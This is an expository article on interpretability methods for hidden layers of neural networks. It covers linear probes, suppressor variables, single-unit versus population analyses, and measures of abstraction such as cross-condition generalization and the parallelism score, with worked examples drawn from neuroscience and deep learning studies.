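# Finding task-relevant abstractions in neural network layers with population subspaces

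## Units, directions and subspaces in a hidden layer

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces a new one. A unit is one position in such a list, such as a single neuron or one channel of an image network, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Nobody decides in advance what their units represent. Training adjusts the network's weights to produce the right outputs, so researchers who want to know whether a hidden layer separates animals from other things, or contains any information about which rule currently applies, have to infer this from the activations.

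Looking at units one by one is sometimes enough to show what a layer represents. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes an image network whose early units respond to edges and whose final units respond to particular kinds of object. Some units in between have no description that a person would understand. A layer with such units may still represent a category, but spread over many units and so mixed with other information that no single unit shows it. Population-subspace methods search the layer's joint activity for a few directions, each a weighted combination of units, along which the category becomes visible. The aim is often to find an abstraction, which is a format of representation that holds across conditions. For example, the same combination of units would separate animals from other things both in daylight and at night.

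### Activation space

For each input, a layer with N units produces N activations, which, written in order, form the activation vector x = (x₁, …, x_N). This vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and each unit's activation gives the point's position along that unit's axis. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) uses the neuroscience term for this space, neural state space, for both brains and artificial networks. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points, and we can study what the layer represents by studying the cloud's shape. The cloud can't be drawn for a layer of several thousand units, but the algebra is the same as for two or three.

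A direction in this space consists of N weights, w = (w₁, …, w_N). The position of a point along it is the weighted sum w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_Nx_N. If the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, this sum is a true distance along the line, but the scale makes no difference for telling two groups of points apart. The axis of a single unit is the direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the rest. Directions that combine several units are also worth considering, because each unit of the next layer in a standard network begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations that reach it. Later layers can therefore use such a direction as easily as a single unit.

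Several directions span a subspace, the set of all activation vectors you can get by adding multiples of them. Two directions span a plane unless they lie along the same line. Projecting a point onto a subspace means finding the nearest point in it. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the coordinates of that nearest point are the weighted sums, one per direction.

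Suppose a layer has three units and an input gives the activations (3.4, 2.4, 5). We can project these onto the plane spanned by the third unit's axis, (0, 0, 1), and the slanted direction (0.71, −0.71, 0). The coordinates in that plane are 5 and 0.71 × (3.4 − 2.4) = 0.71. The projection discards anything along (0.71, 0.71, 0), so an input with activations (103.4, 102.4, 5) would have the same coordinates. That loss is welcome if the discarded part is of no interest, but it is hard to choose a subspace for which this is true.

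### Task variables and probes

A task variable is a property of the input or situation that the correct response depends on. A nuisance variable is a property that changes the activations but that the investigator is not looking for. For a network that sorts photographs into animals and other things, whether the picture shows an animal is a task variable, and its brightness is usually a nuisance variable. If the investigator is instead studying how the same layer handles lighting, whether the picture shows an animal becomes a nuisance variable.

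Researchers usually use a probe to check whether a layer carries a variable. A single-unit probe measures how well one unit's activation alone predicts the category. With two categories, the simplest version guesses "animal" when the activation is above a threshold and "other" when it is below. A linear probe is a linear classifier that uses the whole activation vector x. It computes w·x + b and guesses one category if the result is positive and the other if it is negative. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b, and researchers then measure how often the probe is right on examples not used in training.

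The points where w·x + b equals zero form a flat boundary, which is a line for two units, a plane for three, and a hyperplane for larger layers. The probe succeeds to the extent that the two categories fall on opposite sides of this boundary. Chung and Abbott explain that the categories are linearly separable if a hyperplane can divide them completely. If only a curved surface can divide them, a linear probe will do worse than the information in the layer allows.

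A threshold on one unit is a linear probe with every other weight set to zero. Given enough training examples, the best linear probe on a layer therefore does at least as well as the best threshold on any of its units. A layer of two units is enough to show how much better the probe can do.

### A category that one unit hides and two units reveal

Let c be the category, which is +1 or −1 equally often. Let s be a nuisance variable that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of c. The two units respond like this:

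- unit 1 = 3s + c + noise
- unit 2 = 3s + noise

The two noise terms are independent of each other and of everything else, and each is normal with variance 0.01. The set-up is a variant of one that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues devised for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). In those recordings, the nuisance might be the patient's heartbeat.

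Unit 1 depends on the category, but the nuisance affects it much more. A change of category moves the unit's average from −1 to +1, while the term 3s has a standard deviation of 3. The best threshold is zero, which gives the right category with probability Φ(1/√9.01), or about 63%, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Someone probing a large layer one unit at a time might well miss such a unit. Unit 2 does not depend on c, so no threshold on it can beat 50%.

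Subtracting one unit from the other cancels the 3s terms and leaves c plus the difference of two small noise terms, which has a variance of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.14. The category is then roughly seven standard deviations from the threshold, so the guess is wrong less than once in a trillion inputs. Adding the units instead doubles the nuisance term and makes the guess less accurate than using unit 1 alone.

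| What the probe reads | What it contains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 3s + c + noise | about 63% |
| Unit 2 | 3s + noise | 50% |
| Unit 1 + unit 2 | 6s + c + noise | about 57% |
| Unit 1 − unit 2 | c + noise | almost 100% |

Two inputs, with the noise left out, show how a unit with no category information of its own can make such a difference. Input A has c = +1 and s = 0.8, so unit 1 is at 3.4. Input B has c = −1 and s = 1.5, so unit 1 is at 3.5. Unit 1 is almost the same for both, although their categories are opposite. An activation of about 3.4 could come from a moderate nuisance with the category pushing it up, or from a large nuisance with the category pushing it down. Unit 2 measures only the nuisance, and is at 2.4 for input A and 4.5 for input B. Unit 1 is above unit 2 for input A and below it for input B, so the two activations together determine the category, even though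 unit 2 alone is independent of it.

Statisticians call a measurement like unit 2 a suppressor variable. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyze the noiseless version, in which the uninformative measurement predicts the category no better than chance and the weights (1, −1) recover the category perfectly. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give an everyday example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose that a disease is associated with high blood pressure but not with age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a good model will still use age to correct the blood pressure reading. They suggest that lighting or weather could play the same role in image classification.

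The 63% accuracy of the best threshold on unit 1 depends on the test inputs as much as on the unit. If every test input had the same value of the nuisance s, the best threshold would be right almost every time, and an investigator who had not varied s would report that unit 1 was an excellent category detector. Subtraction works only because both units contain the same nuisance on the same input. Shuffling unit 2's activations among inputs of the same category would leave each unit looking the same when examined alone, but the difference would then contain two unrelated nuisance terms and would classify only about 59% of inputs correctly. The best linear probe would ignore unit 2 and return to 63% accuracy.

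Neuroscientists have run this shuffling test on real neurons. *Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons* concerns people who held pictures from five categories in mind. One group of neurons in the hippocampus fired in step with an interaction between two brain rhythms. Some of these neurons had no category preference, and a linear decoder trained on their firing while the pictures were shown was right 26% of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from the 20% expected by guessing. A decoder trained on category-selective neurons was right 73% of the time. Yet removing the rhythm-following neurons from a larger ensemble made the remembered category harder to decode, and removing only the ones without a category preference had a similar effect. When the researchers shuffled trials within conditions, which destroys the fluctuations that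 neurons share, removing the group no longer made a significant difference. In the amygdala, the corresponding neurons improved decoding even after shuffling, so they must do more than cancel shared noise.

### Reading the weights

Even when a linear probe succeeds, its weights can misrepresent where the category information is. In the two-unit example, the weights 1 and −1 are equal in size, but unit 2 has no category information. Haufe and colleagues wrote their 2013 paper largely to warn about this, since a surgeon who relied on the weights as a map might cut in the wrong place. In another of their examples, which is more extreme, two classes differ in their average on channel 1 but not on channel 2, and the channels' correlations with the class label are 0.83 and 0.04. The best linear classifier raises the correlation to 0.92 by putting twice as much weight on channel 2 as on channel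 1.

For linear probes, their remedy is to compute the covariance between each channel and the probe's output. When the probe is the difference between the two units above, the covariance is 1.01 for unit 1 and −0.01 for unit 2, which correctly places the category in unit 1. So the direction in which a category moves the activity can differ from the best direction for reading the category. Here the category moves the points along unit 1's axis, but the best direction for reading it is the diagonal (1, −1), about 45 degrees away. The two directions are the same if the rest of the variation is equally strong in every direction.

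The diagonal also accounts for less than 3% of the two units' total variance, so it is easy to miss by looking only at where activity varies most. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance without using labels, would put the nuisance first.

### Where the approach came from

Analysing many units together is a practice that comes from neuroscience. The field long concentrated on single neurons with clear preferences, partly because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, recording techniques allowed little else. Newer electrodes and imaging methods could record hundreds of neurons at once. By then, researchers were finding that neurons with clean preferences are relatively uncommon. They were also finding that neurons with ambiguous responses, including those with mixed selectivity (which respond to several variables at once), often hold a good deal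 of information about the task, especially as a group. Researchers turned to dimensionality reduction, which describes many measurements with a few variables. In *Dimensionality reduction for large-scale neural recordings*, Cunningham and Yu (2014) asked what one can learn from a recorded population beyond what its neurons show individually. Some of the techniques, such as targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR) and demixed PCA (dPCA), use the experimenter's knowledge of the task to choose the directions. Artificial networks were a natural next subject because an investigator can record every unit for any input and change the activations at will. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain such networks' behaviour from their internal workings, have adopted related tools. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give the example of representation engineering, which locates and edits a model's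 internal representations of concepts and drew on a population-level view of the brain.

The answer was easy to find in the two-unit layer because we could read the formulas for both units. A trained network doesn't provide such formulas, and its layers may have thousands of units and many nuisance variables. The remaining questions are what single-unit tests miss in practice, which method finds it, and how close to the input any of these methods can find an abstraction.

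## Why testing units one at a time can miss a category

The two-unit layer is an invented example, but it suggests a general argument. Units often respond to several variables at once. A single-unit probe can't tell those variables apart, so the other variables act as noise when it tests for the category. A weighted sum of units can cancel some of that noise. Testing every unit in a layer one at a time can therefore miss a category that the layer as a whole represents. Each step of this argument holds only under certain conditions, which some networks meet much better than others.

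### Units that respond to several variables

The classic evidence for mixed selectivity comes from monkeys that had to remember a sequence of objects. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in complex tasks. Individual cells responded to mixtures of several aspects of the task. The researchers could still decode an aspect from the population even after they altered the data to remove every cell's selectivity for it. The remaining information had to lie in how the cells responded to combinations of that aspect with others. For example, a cell might fire more under one instruction than another after some sequences, and less after others, so that it has no overall preference for either instruction.

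A cell like that mixes its variables nonlinearly, because one variable changes the effect of another. In linear mixing, each variable adds its own contribution, as in the two-unit layer's 3s + c. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, linear mixing is only marginally present in brain recordings, so the invented example is simpler than most of what neuroscientists find.

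Mixing is common but not universal. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes prefrontal neurons in monkeys that compared numbers. Some neurons responded only to the number, only to its place in the order, or only to the decision, while others combined these. Artificial networks also vary. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a simulated network with random internal connections, in which 99.9% of 1,000 units responded to the choice in a way that depended on the phase of the task. In the trained network of *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, which had to attend to either colour or motion, only about 22% of units responded to both the rule and the stimuli. The two studies used different criteria, so the percentages aren't strictly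 comparable, but an investigator can't assume that all units mix variables or that none do.

### What a weighted sum can cancel

Suppose that a layer's activation vector is

x = c·a + s₁b₁ + … + s_K b_K + noise,

where c is the category (+1 or −1) and s₁ to s_K are nuisance variables. The vector a lists how far the category moves each unit, and each vector b_k does the same for one nuisance. A probe that reads only unit i gets the category multiplied by aᵢ, plus whatever all the nuisances contribute to that unit. If those contributions vary much more than aᵢ, the probe is close to guessing.

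Nuisance k adds s_k(w·b_k) to the output of a linear probe with weights w, and this term is zero when w·b_k = 0. The probe can therefore cancel every nuisance and keep the category unless a is a linear combination of the b vectors. In the two-unit layer, a is (1, 0) and b is (3, 3), so the weights (1, −1) cancel the nuisance and keep the category. If the category had moved both units equally, a would be (1, 1), which is parallel to b, and no weights could cancel the nuisance without also cancelling the category. Such complete overlap is unlikely in a layer with many more units than nuisances, but partial overlap is more realistic. Cancelling the nuisances then removes part of the category signal too, and noise private to each unit may obscure the rest.

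If two categories are linearly separable, at least one unit must have a different average for each. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the units' averages, so if every unit had the same average for both categories, every weighted sum would too, and no linear probe could separate the categories completely. When single-unit tests miss a linearly separable category, either the shift in the average is too small relative to the unit's other variation, or the investigator has too few examples.

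### Weak signals, shared nuisances and exclusive-or

In the simplest case, testing units one at a time can miss a category because it shifts many units by only a little. If the noise is independent across units, one unit's noise can't be used to cancel another's, but pooling still helps because the noise averages out. The distance between the categories, measured in standard deviations, then grows with the square root of the number of units.

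With a shared nuisance, as in the two-unit layer, the improvement comes from subtraction, and two units may be enough.

Linear combinations of units fail when the category exists only in their joint pattern. Suppose a network sees two pictures. Unit 1 is at +1 if the first shows an animal and at −1 if it doesn't, and unit 2 does the same for the second. Let the category be "exactly one picture shows an animal" (an exclusive-or). Each unit is at +1 half the time whether or not the category applies, so neither predicts the category alone. The four possible pairs of activations are the corners of a square, with the two categories on opposite diagonals. No straight line separates them, so the best linear probe classifies only three of the four corners correctly. Multiplying the two activations gives the right answer every time. A linear probe also works if the layer has a third unit that is active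 only when both pictures show animals. That unit mixes the two variables nonlinearly, and Rigotti and colleagues argued that such mixing is valuable because it lets a simple readout compute many more functions of the task.

The shuffling test, which breaks the relationships between units within each category, helps tell these situations apart. The weak-signal row below shows a hypothetical case of 512 independent units whose averages differ between the categories by 0.136 standard deviations, which matches the face-recognition network discussed next.

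| Where the category is | Best single unit | Best linear probe | Best linear probe after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal in 512 units | 53% | 94% | 94% |
| Signal under a shared nuisance | 63% | almost 100% | 63% |
| Exclusive-or of two units | 50% | 75% | 50% |

### Gender and viewpoint in a face network

*Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020) studied a 101-layer network trained on 5.7 million images to recognise people. The network's top layer describes each face with 512 units. The researchers gave it about 22,000 images of 3,531 people and tested how well they could identify the person, classify the person's gender and estimate the angle of the head from random groups of units. The groups ranged in size from all 512 units down to 2, and the researchers drew 50 random groups at each size.

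Identification worked almost as well with a small fraction of the units as with all of them. The researchers scored it as the probability that the network's responses to two images of the same person are more alike than its responses to two images of different people. Guessing would score 0.5. The score was almost 1 with all the units, 0.95 with 16 of them (about 3% of the layer), 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two. The choice of units made little difference. Differences between people accounted for 69% of the variance in the average unit, and the units were nearly uncorrelated, so each one added new information.

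The results for gender and viewpoint were different. A linear classifier using all 512 units identified gender correctly 91.1% of the time, and its accuracy fell steadily as the researchers removed units. With the whole layer, they could estimate the head's angle to within 7.35 degrees. With 32 units, the estimate was no better than chance, and an accurate estimate required nearly half the layer. On average, gender accounted for only 0.45% of a unit's variance, and viewpoint for 0.20%. If activations are roughly normally distributed, a classifier using one unit with the average gender effect would be right about 53% of the time on equal numbers of men and women.

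In a strict significance test, 71.5% of the units passed for gender and 54.7% for viewpoint. The gender figure is probably too high, because the test treated several images of the same person as independent observations. Even so, whether gender can be found in single units of this layer depends heavily on the criterion. A test of average responses over thousands of images detects gender in most units, but no single unit classifies gender well. Parde and colleagues point out that a neuroscientist recording from these units would take them to be tuned to identity and would overlook gender and viewpoint.

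The contrast is greater with less data. With 100 images of men and 100 of women, all of different people, a unit-by-unit search of the imaginary layer from the table would flag about one of the 512 units at the same significance threshold. A simple linear probe trained on the same 200 images, with each weight set to the difference between the two groups' averages for that unit, would classify new faces with about 86% accuracy. The best possible weights would reach 94%, close to the 91.1% that Parde and colleagues measured. Weak, independent signals are therefore enough to explain their gender result, without supposing that the classifier was also cancelling shared nuisances.

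Principal components separated the attributes better than individual units did. Identity was concentrated in roughly the first 150 components, gender in those from about 150 to 200, and viewpoint in later ones, while each unit's axis overlapped with all the components about equally. *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* (Parde, Colón and colleagues, 2021) is the later journal version of this work.

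Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, found single units that were selective for particular people. These units could also tell new faces apart, and manipulating the network showed that they mattered to recognition. This fits with the results above, because face networks learn to separate identities, and Parde and colleagues found identity information in every unit. Training didn't reward the attributes that required pooling across units.

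### Single units and populations across VGG-16

In some networks, the information in single units is a good guide to the information in the population. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) sampled 250 units from each layer of VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier, and showed the network 1,500 photographs. For each unit, they calculated the mutual information between its activation and the photograph's category, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They also trained linear probes to distinguish ten categories using groups of 100 units.

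Category information in single units stayed low and flat for about half of the network's depth, rose in the later convolutional layers and then jumped in the final ones. Probe accuracy rose along with it, which is evidence against the idea that populations routinely hold categories that can't be detected in single units. But the two measures aren't equivalent. In a version of the network with random weights, the probes still beat chance even though information in single units showed no trend.

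The late rise is further evidence against relying on unit searches. Each layer of VGG-16 computes its activations entirely from the layer before, so a layer as a whole can't gain information about the category, although single units can, as Muratore and colleagues note. When single units gain information in later layers, the network must be concentrating information that was spread more widely across units in earlier layers. The units' information about contrast peaked in the third convolutional layer, and their information about edge orientation peaked in the fifth, before both declined. Fewer variables therefore compete with the category in a single-unit probe late in the network than in the middle.

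In the first half of the network, the probes did about equally well with trained and random weights. This result is discouraging for the search for categories in early layers, but the test was hard. The probes read only 100 units, and each first-layer unit takes input from a 3 × 3 pixel patch, so in that layer they covered only a few small, scattered parts of the image.

### Removing selective units

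Other researchers have tested whether networks depend on the units that a search would pick out. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) scored each unit's class selectivity as the difference between its average activation for the class that activates it most and its average for the other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages. They then ablated units one at a time, by fixing the unit's activation at zero, and measured how much the network's performance dropped.

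A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the damage from deleting a unit was 0.095. In an 11-layer image classifier it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though almost all of this effect came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made units less selective for single classes but raised their mutual information with class. It therefore encouraged units that carry information about several classes, which a search for selective units would miss. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units could mislead people about how a network works.

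In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy is too coarse a measure. They tested AlexNet, a 2012 image network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units caused a drop of over 10% in at least one class. Selectivity did predict the damage to individual classes, since the affected classes usually matched what the unit responded to. The largest of 365 drops will always look big beside the average, but chance wouldn't explain this match.

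Both studies show that working one unit at a time causes problems in ablation similar to those in probing, though neither tested whether a category is readable from a layer. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. If a class depends on many units, removing one may do little harm even when the group is essential.

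### Are the unit axes arbitrary?

Some researchers go further and argue that a single unit is no more meaningful than any random weighted combination of units. The best-known test of this idea is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which matched the units of image networks to a library of labelled visual concepts, such as colours, textures and objects. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the regions that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the regions people had labelled with that concept.

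The researchers then randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new axis mixed all 256 units. A rotation preserves the distances between points and loses no information, because the next layer could undo it exactly. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations produced smaller falls. If units were no better than random directions, the number should have stayed about the same. The extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant reduction in both networks tested.

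This is good evidence that searching unit by unit is worthwhile in such a layer. It is weaker evidence against looking for combinations, because it compares units with random directions, whereas population methods choose their directions for a purpose. Bau and colleagues also expected that a concept would often align with several units together. The result does not hold in every layer or network. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) reports that the share of interpretable axes tended to increase with rotation away from the units, both in ConvNeXt, a newer image network, and inside the blocks of a ResNet-50.

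The activation function, the nonlinear step that follows the weighted sums in most layers, is probably part of the explanation. It usually acts on each unit separately, for example by setting negative values to zero, so the result depends on which axes the network uses. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) separates the activation function's axes from the ordinary unit axes and reports that trained representations line up with the activation function's axes, so the unit axes are not special in themselves. Training objectives can have a similar effect. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) notes that the dimensions of a learned representation are often interchangeable, and argues that Matryoshka learning, which requires the first few dimensions to be useful without the rest, gives them an identity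 tied to the task.

Language models are a harder test, because their main activation vector, the residual stream, has no activation function acting on each coordinate. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) examined the residual stream in 12 models. They matched each unit of one model to the most similar unit of another on some sentences, measured the correlation on others, and repeated this after random rotations. The average correlation was 0.27 for the real units and 0.25 for the rotated ones, a small gap that appeared in all 12 comparisons. The real units were also better matches on average for brain recordings and linguistic features such as correct grammar. Most of the advantage developed during training. But rotations optimised to match the targets did better than the real units in every model, usually by a wide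 margin.

De Varda and colleagues conclude that the axes of language models are neither arbitrary nor fully meaningful, and that most of the relevant structure isn't aligned with single units. They add that in image networks and sensory areas of the brain, the units come much closer to the best possible axes. That would help explain why *Network Dissection* gave such a favourable result for an image classifier. But even image networks have structure that isn't visible in single units. Chen and Bonner (2026) report in a conference abstract, *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, that the principal components of a ResNet-50 develop in order during training, with the largest almost complete after one pass through the data, while individual units show no such order.

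### When a unit search is enough

Searching for a single unit is enough to show that a category is present if the investigator chooses the unit on one set of inputs and tests it on another. Otherwise, the best of several thousand units will look good by luck. The likely nuisance variables must also vary across the inputs, or a poor unit may look like an excellent detector.

Testing units one at a time may also be enough to describe how a layer represents the category. An easy way to check is to train a linear probe on the same activations. If the best unit does nearly as well as the probe, combining units adds little. This is most likely near the output of a classifier, in layers where the activation function acts on each unit, and for categories that the training directly rewarded. If the probe does much better, the shuffling test can help show whether the probe is adding up weak signals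 or using relationships between units.

Testing units one at a time can't show that a category is absent. A failed linear probe is better evidence, especially with many examples, but it still can't rule out a category encoded as an exclusive-or.

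## The difference between a decodable category and an abstract one

A linear probe that succeeds shows that a layer contains a category, but not what format the category has there. Suppose a probe can tell photographs of animals from other photographs by reading a hidden layer. Researchers sometimes treat a result like this as support for any of four claims, which call for different evidence:

- The category is decodable, which means that some function of the activations, however complicated, predicts it.
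- The category is linearly decodable, which means that a weighted sum of the activations predicts it.
- The category is abstract, which means that the direction separating animals from other things stays the same when other variables change.
- The network uses the category, which means that its output depends on the part of the activity that represents the category.

Being decodable is a very weak property. If a network classifies animals correctly, the category is decodable even from the pixels, because the network itself computes it from them. The exclusive-or category in the previous section is decodable but not linearly decodable. A category can also be linearly decodable without being abstract. For example, a layer could have one direction that separates animals from other things in daylight and an unrelated one at night, and a linear probe trained on both kinds of photograph might succeed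 by combining the two. Later layers may not use a direction that a probe can read, and they may rely on a category that isn't abstract, so testing whether they use a category requires changing the activations.

### Why a few conditions are easy to separate

A condition is one combination of the variables in an experiment, such as a red square. Experiments often have only a handful of conditions, while layers have hundreds of units, and this makes linear decoding much easier than it sounds. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many ways a hyperplane can divide P points in N dimensions. The points must be in general position, which in three dimensions means that no four of them lie on one plane. The number of ways to assign the points to two labelled sides is then

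2 × [C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, N)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For eight points in three dimensions, this is 2 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 128, or half of the 256 possible labellings. In seven dimensions it is all 256. In general, a hyperplane can produce every possible division once N is at least P − 1.

Even if a layer of 100 units responded to eight conditions with random activation vectors, a linear probe could separate any four conditions from the other four, including groups that have nothing in common. So if "animal" is linearly decodable in an experiment with eight conditions, we have learned little more than that the layer responds differently to each condition.

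Testing the probe on new examples doesn't solve this problem. If the new examples come from the same eight conditions, the probe can classify them correctly just by learning which side each condition belongs on. Such testing does guard against the related problem of overfitting, since a probe on 100 units can fit any labelling of 101 training examples in general position.

Noise makes separation harder than Cover's theorem suggests, because each condition produces a cloud of points instead of a single point. Chung and Abbott describe manifold capacity, a measure that extends this kind of calculation to clouds. Capacity falls as the clouds get larger or spread into more dimensions.

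The problem is easy to produce in a real network. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 units to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even, and whether they were larger than 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. Linear probes on the second hidden layer recovered all 35 with near-perfect accuracy, although the network was trained to report only two of them.

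### Measuring the arrangement of conditions

Bernardi and colleagues used three measures to describe how a population arranges its conditions. One is the shattering dimensionality, which is the average accuracy of linear probes over all dichotomies that split the conditions into two equal groups. The investigator trains a separate probe for each dichotomy and tests it on new examples of the same conditions. Chance is 0.5, and the digit network scored 0.96. A high value means that a simple readout could compute many functions of the conditions, which is the advantage that Rigotti and colleagues claimed for mixed selectivity. The value doesn't show which variables the layer has organised in a useful way.

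Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) measures how well a probe works on conditions it was not trained on. For odd and even digits, one could train a probe to separate 1, 3 and 5 from 2, 4 and 6, then test it on 7 and 8. There are 16 ways to hold out one digit from each side, and CCGP is the average accuracy over all of them. In the digit network, only the two dichotomies it was trained on had a CCGP significantly different from chance. One could also train the probe on only one or two conditions from each side. Probes trained on more conditions usually generalise better, so CCGP values from two studies are comparable only if both held out the same share of the conditions.

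The parallelism score measures how closely a dichotomy's coding directions align. Each condition on one side of the dichotomy is paired with a condition on the other, and the difference between their mean activation vectors is a coding direction. The score is the average cosine of the angles between these directions, so it is 1 if they are parallel, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Eight conditions give four coding directions and six angles. Bernardi and colleagues did not want to assume which conditions correspond, so they tried all 24 possible pairings and kept the highest average.

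The parallelism score requires no training and is quick to compute, but it doesn't account for noise, and even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer. Suppose that red circles are at −1 along some direction and red squares at +1, while blue circles are at 2 and blue squares at 4. The direction from circle to square is the same for both colours, so the score is 1. A probe trained on red shapes would have its threshold at 0 and classify every blue shape as a square, because colour moves the activity along the same direction as shape. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* explains that transfer depends on the angles between coding directions.

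Two main arrangements of conditions in a population's activity give a variable a high CCGP. One gathers all the conditions of each category around a single point, which loses most of the differences between conditions within a category. The other places the conditions at the corners of a box, with each variable along its own edge, which makes several variables abstract at once. A layer can therefore represent a variable abstractly without discarding everything else. It also doesn't need specialised units, because rotating the box would mix every variable into every unit without affecting how well a linear probe transfers.

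To compare these scores with chance, Bernardi and colleagues built two kinds of null distribution. For decoding accuracy and the parallelism score, they gave every trial a random condition label, separately for each neuron. This destroys almost everything except each neuron's overall range of activity. For CCGP, they moved each condition's mean activity to a random position, keeping the total variance between conditions the same. They then shuffled each condition's noise across neurons and added it back around the new mean. A probe can typically still decode the variables from this arrangement, but none of them is abstract, so a CCGP well above this null is evidence of abstraction and not just decodability. The researchers repeated each procedure many times and treated a score as significant if it was more than two standard deviations from the chance level.

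### Shape and colour in three units

A small example shows how a category can stay perfectly easy to decode while its abstraction disappears. Let a shape s be +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and let a colour c be +1 for red and −1 for blue. A layer has three units, whose mean activity in each condition is (s, c, k·s·c):

| Condition | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | k |
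| Red circle | −1 | 1 | −k |
| Blue square | 1 | −1 | −k |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | k |

Unit 1 responds only to shape and unit 2 only to colour. Unit 3 responds to the exclusive-or of the two, with a strength set by k. A probe trained on all four conditions can always decode shape, because unit 1 alone is enough.

Now compare the coding directions for shape in the two colours. Changing a red circle into a red square moves the activity by (2, 0, 2k), and changing a blue circle into a blue square moves it by (2, 0, −2k). The dot product of these vectors is 4 − 4k², and each has a squared length of 4 + 4k². The parallelism score is therefore

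(1 − k²)/(1 + k²).

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives a more general formula, (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), where ν is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour divided by the strength of shape alone. Here ν is k².

If the noise is equally strong in all directions, a probe trained only on red shapes has weights proportional to (1, 0, k) and a threshold of zero. Its output is 1 − k² for a blue square and −(1 − k²) for a blue circle. When k is below 1, the signs are right and the probe transfers to blue shapes. When k is 1, both outputs are zero, so its accuracy on blue shapes is at chance. When k is above 1, it classifies blue squares as circles and blue circles as squares. The table gives the accuracy when each unit has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

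| k | Parallelism score | Trained and tested on all four conditions | Trained on red, tested on red | Trained on red, tested on blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 98% | 99% | 91% |
| 1 | 0 | 98% | almost 100% | 50% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 98% | almost 100% | 0.4% |

An investigator who used only red shapes would conclude that the representation of shape improved as k increased, because unit 3 adds information about shape when colour is fixed. An investigator who mixed both colours in training would see no change, so only the transfer test reveals the problem.

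Yang and colleagues approximate the accuracy after transfer as Φ(αd/2σ), which reproduces the last column. Here α is the parallelism score, d is the distance between the mean activities for blue squares and blue circles, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise along the probe's direction. The formula assumes that the investigator moves the threshold to the midpoint between the two blue means. Moving it makes no difference in this layer, but it would hide the failure in the earlier example where colour shifted the activity along the shape direction.

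The result also depends on how the investigator pairs or holds out the conditions. The score of −0.6 at k = 2 comes from comparing shapes of the same colour. Pairing red squares with blue circles, and blue squares with red circles, gives a score of 0 at any k. Bernardi and colleagues' procedure keeps the higher of the two scores, so it would report 0 and conceal the reversal. Similarly, a full CCGP average for four conditions would include a probe trained on red squares against blue circles. Shape and colour change together in that training set, so the probe can't separate the two and is at chance on the other two conditions, even at k = 0. Averaging over all four possible training sets would give a CCGP of only 74% for a layer that separates shape and colour perfectly.

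Reversed transfer also occurs in real recordings. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus* found it when a classifier trained to tell from people's neural activity whether their own position on a screen was left or right was then applied to the position of prey.

The accuracy was 73% for prey the person had chosen and 32% for prey the person hadn't. Both were far from the accuracy with shuffled labels. The hippocampus researchers attribute the 32% to an inverted decoding axis, as in the layer with k above 1.

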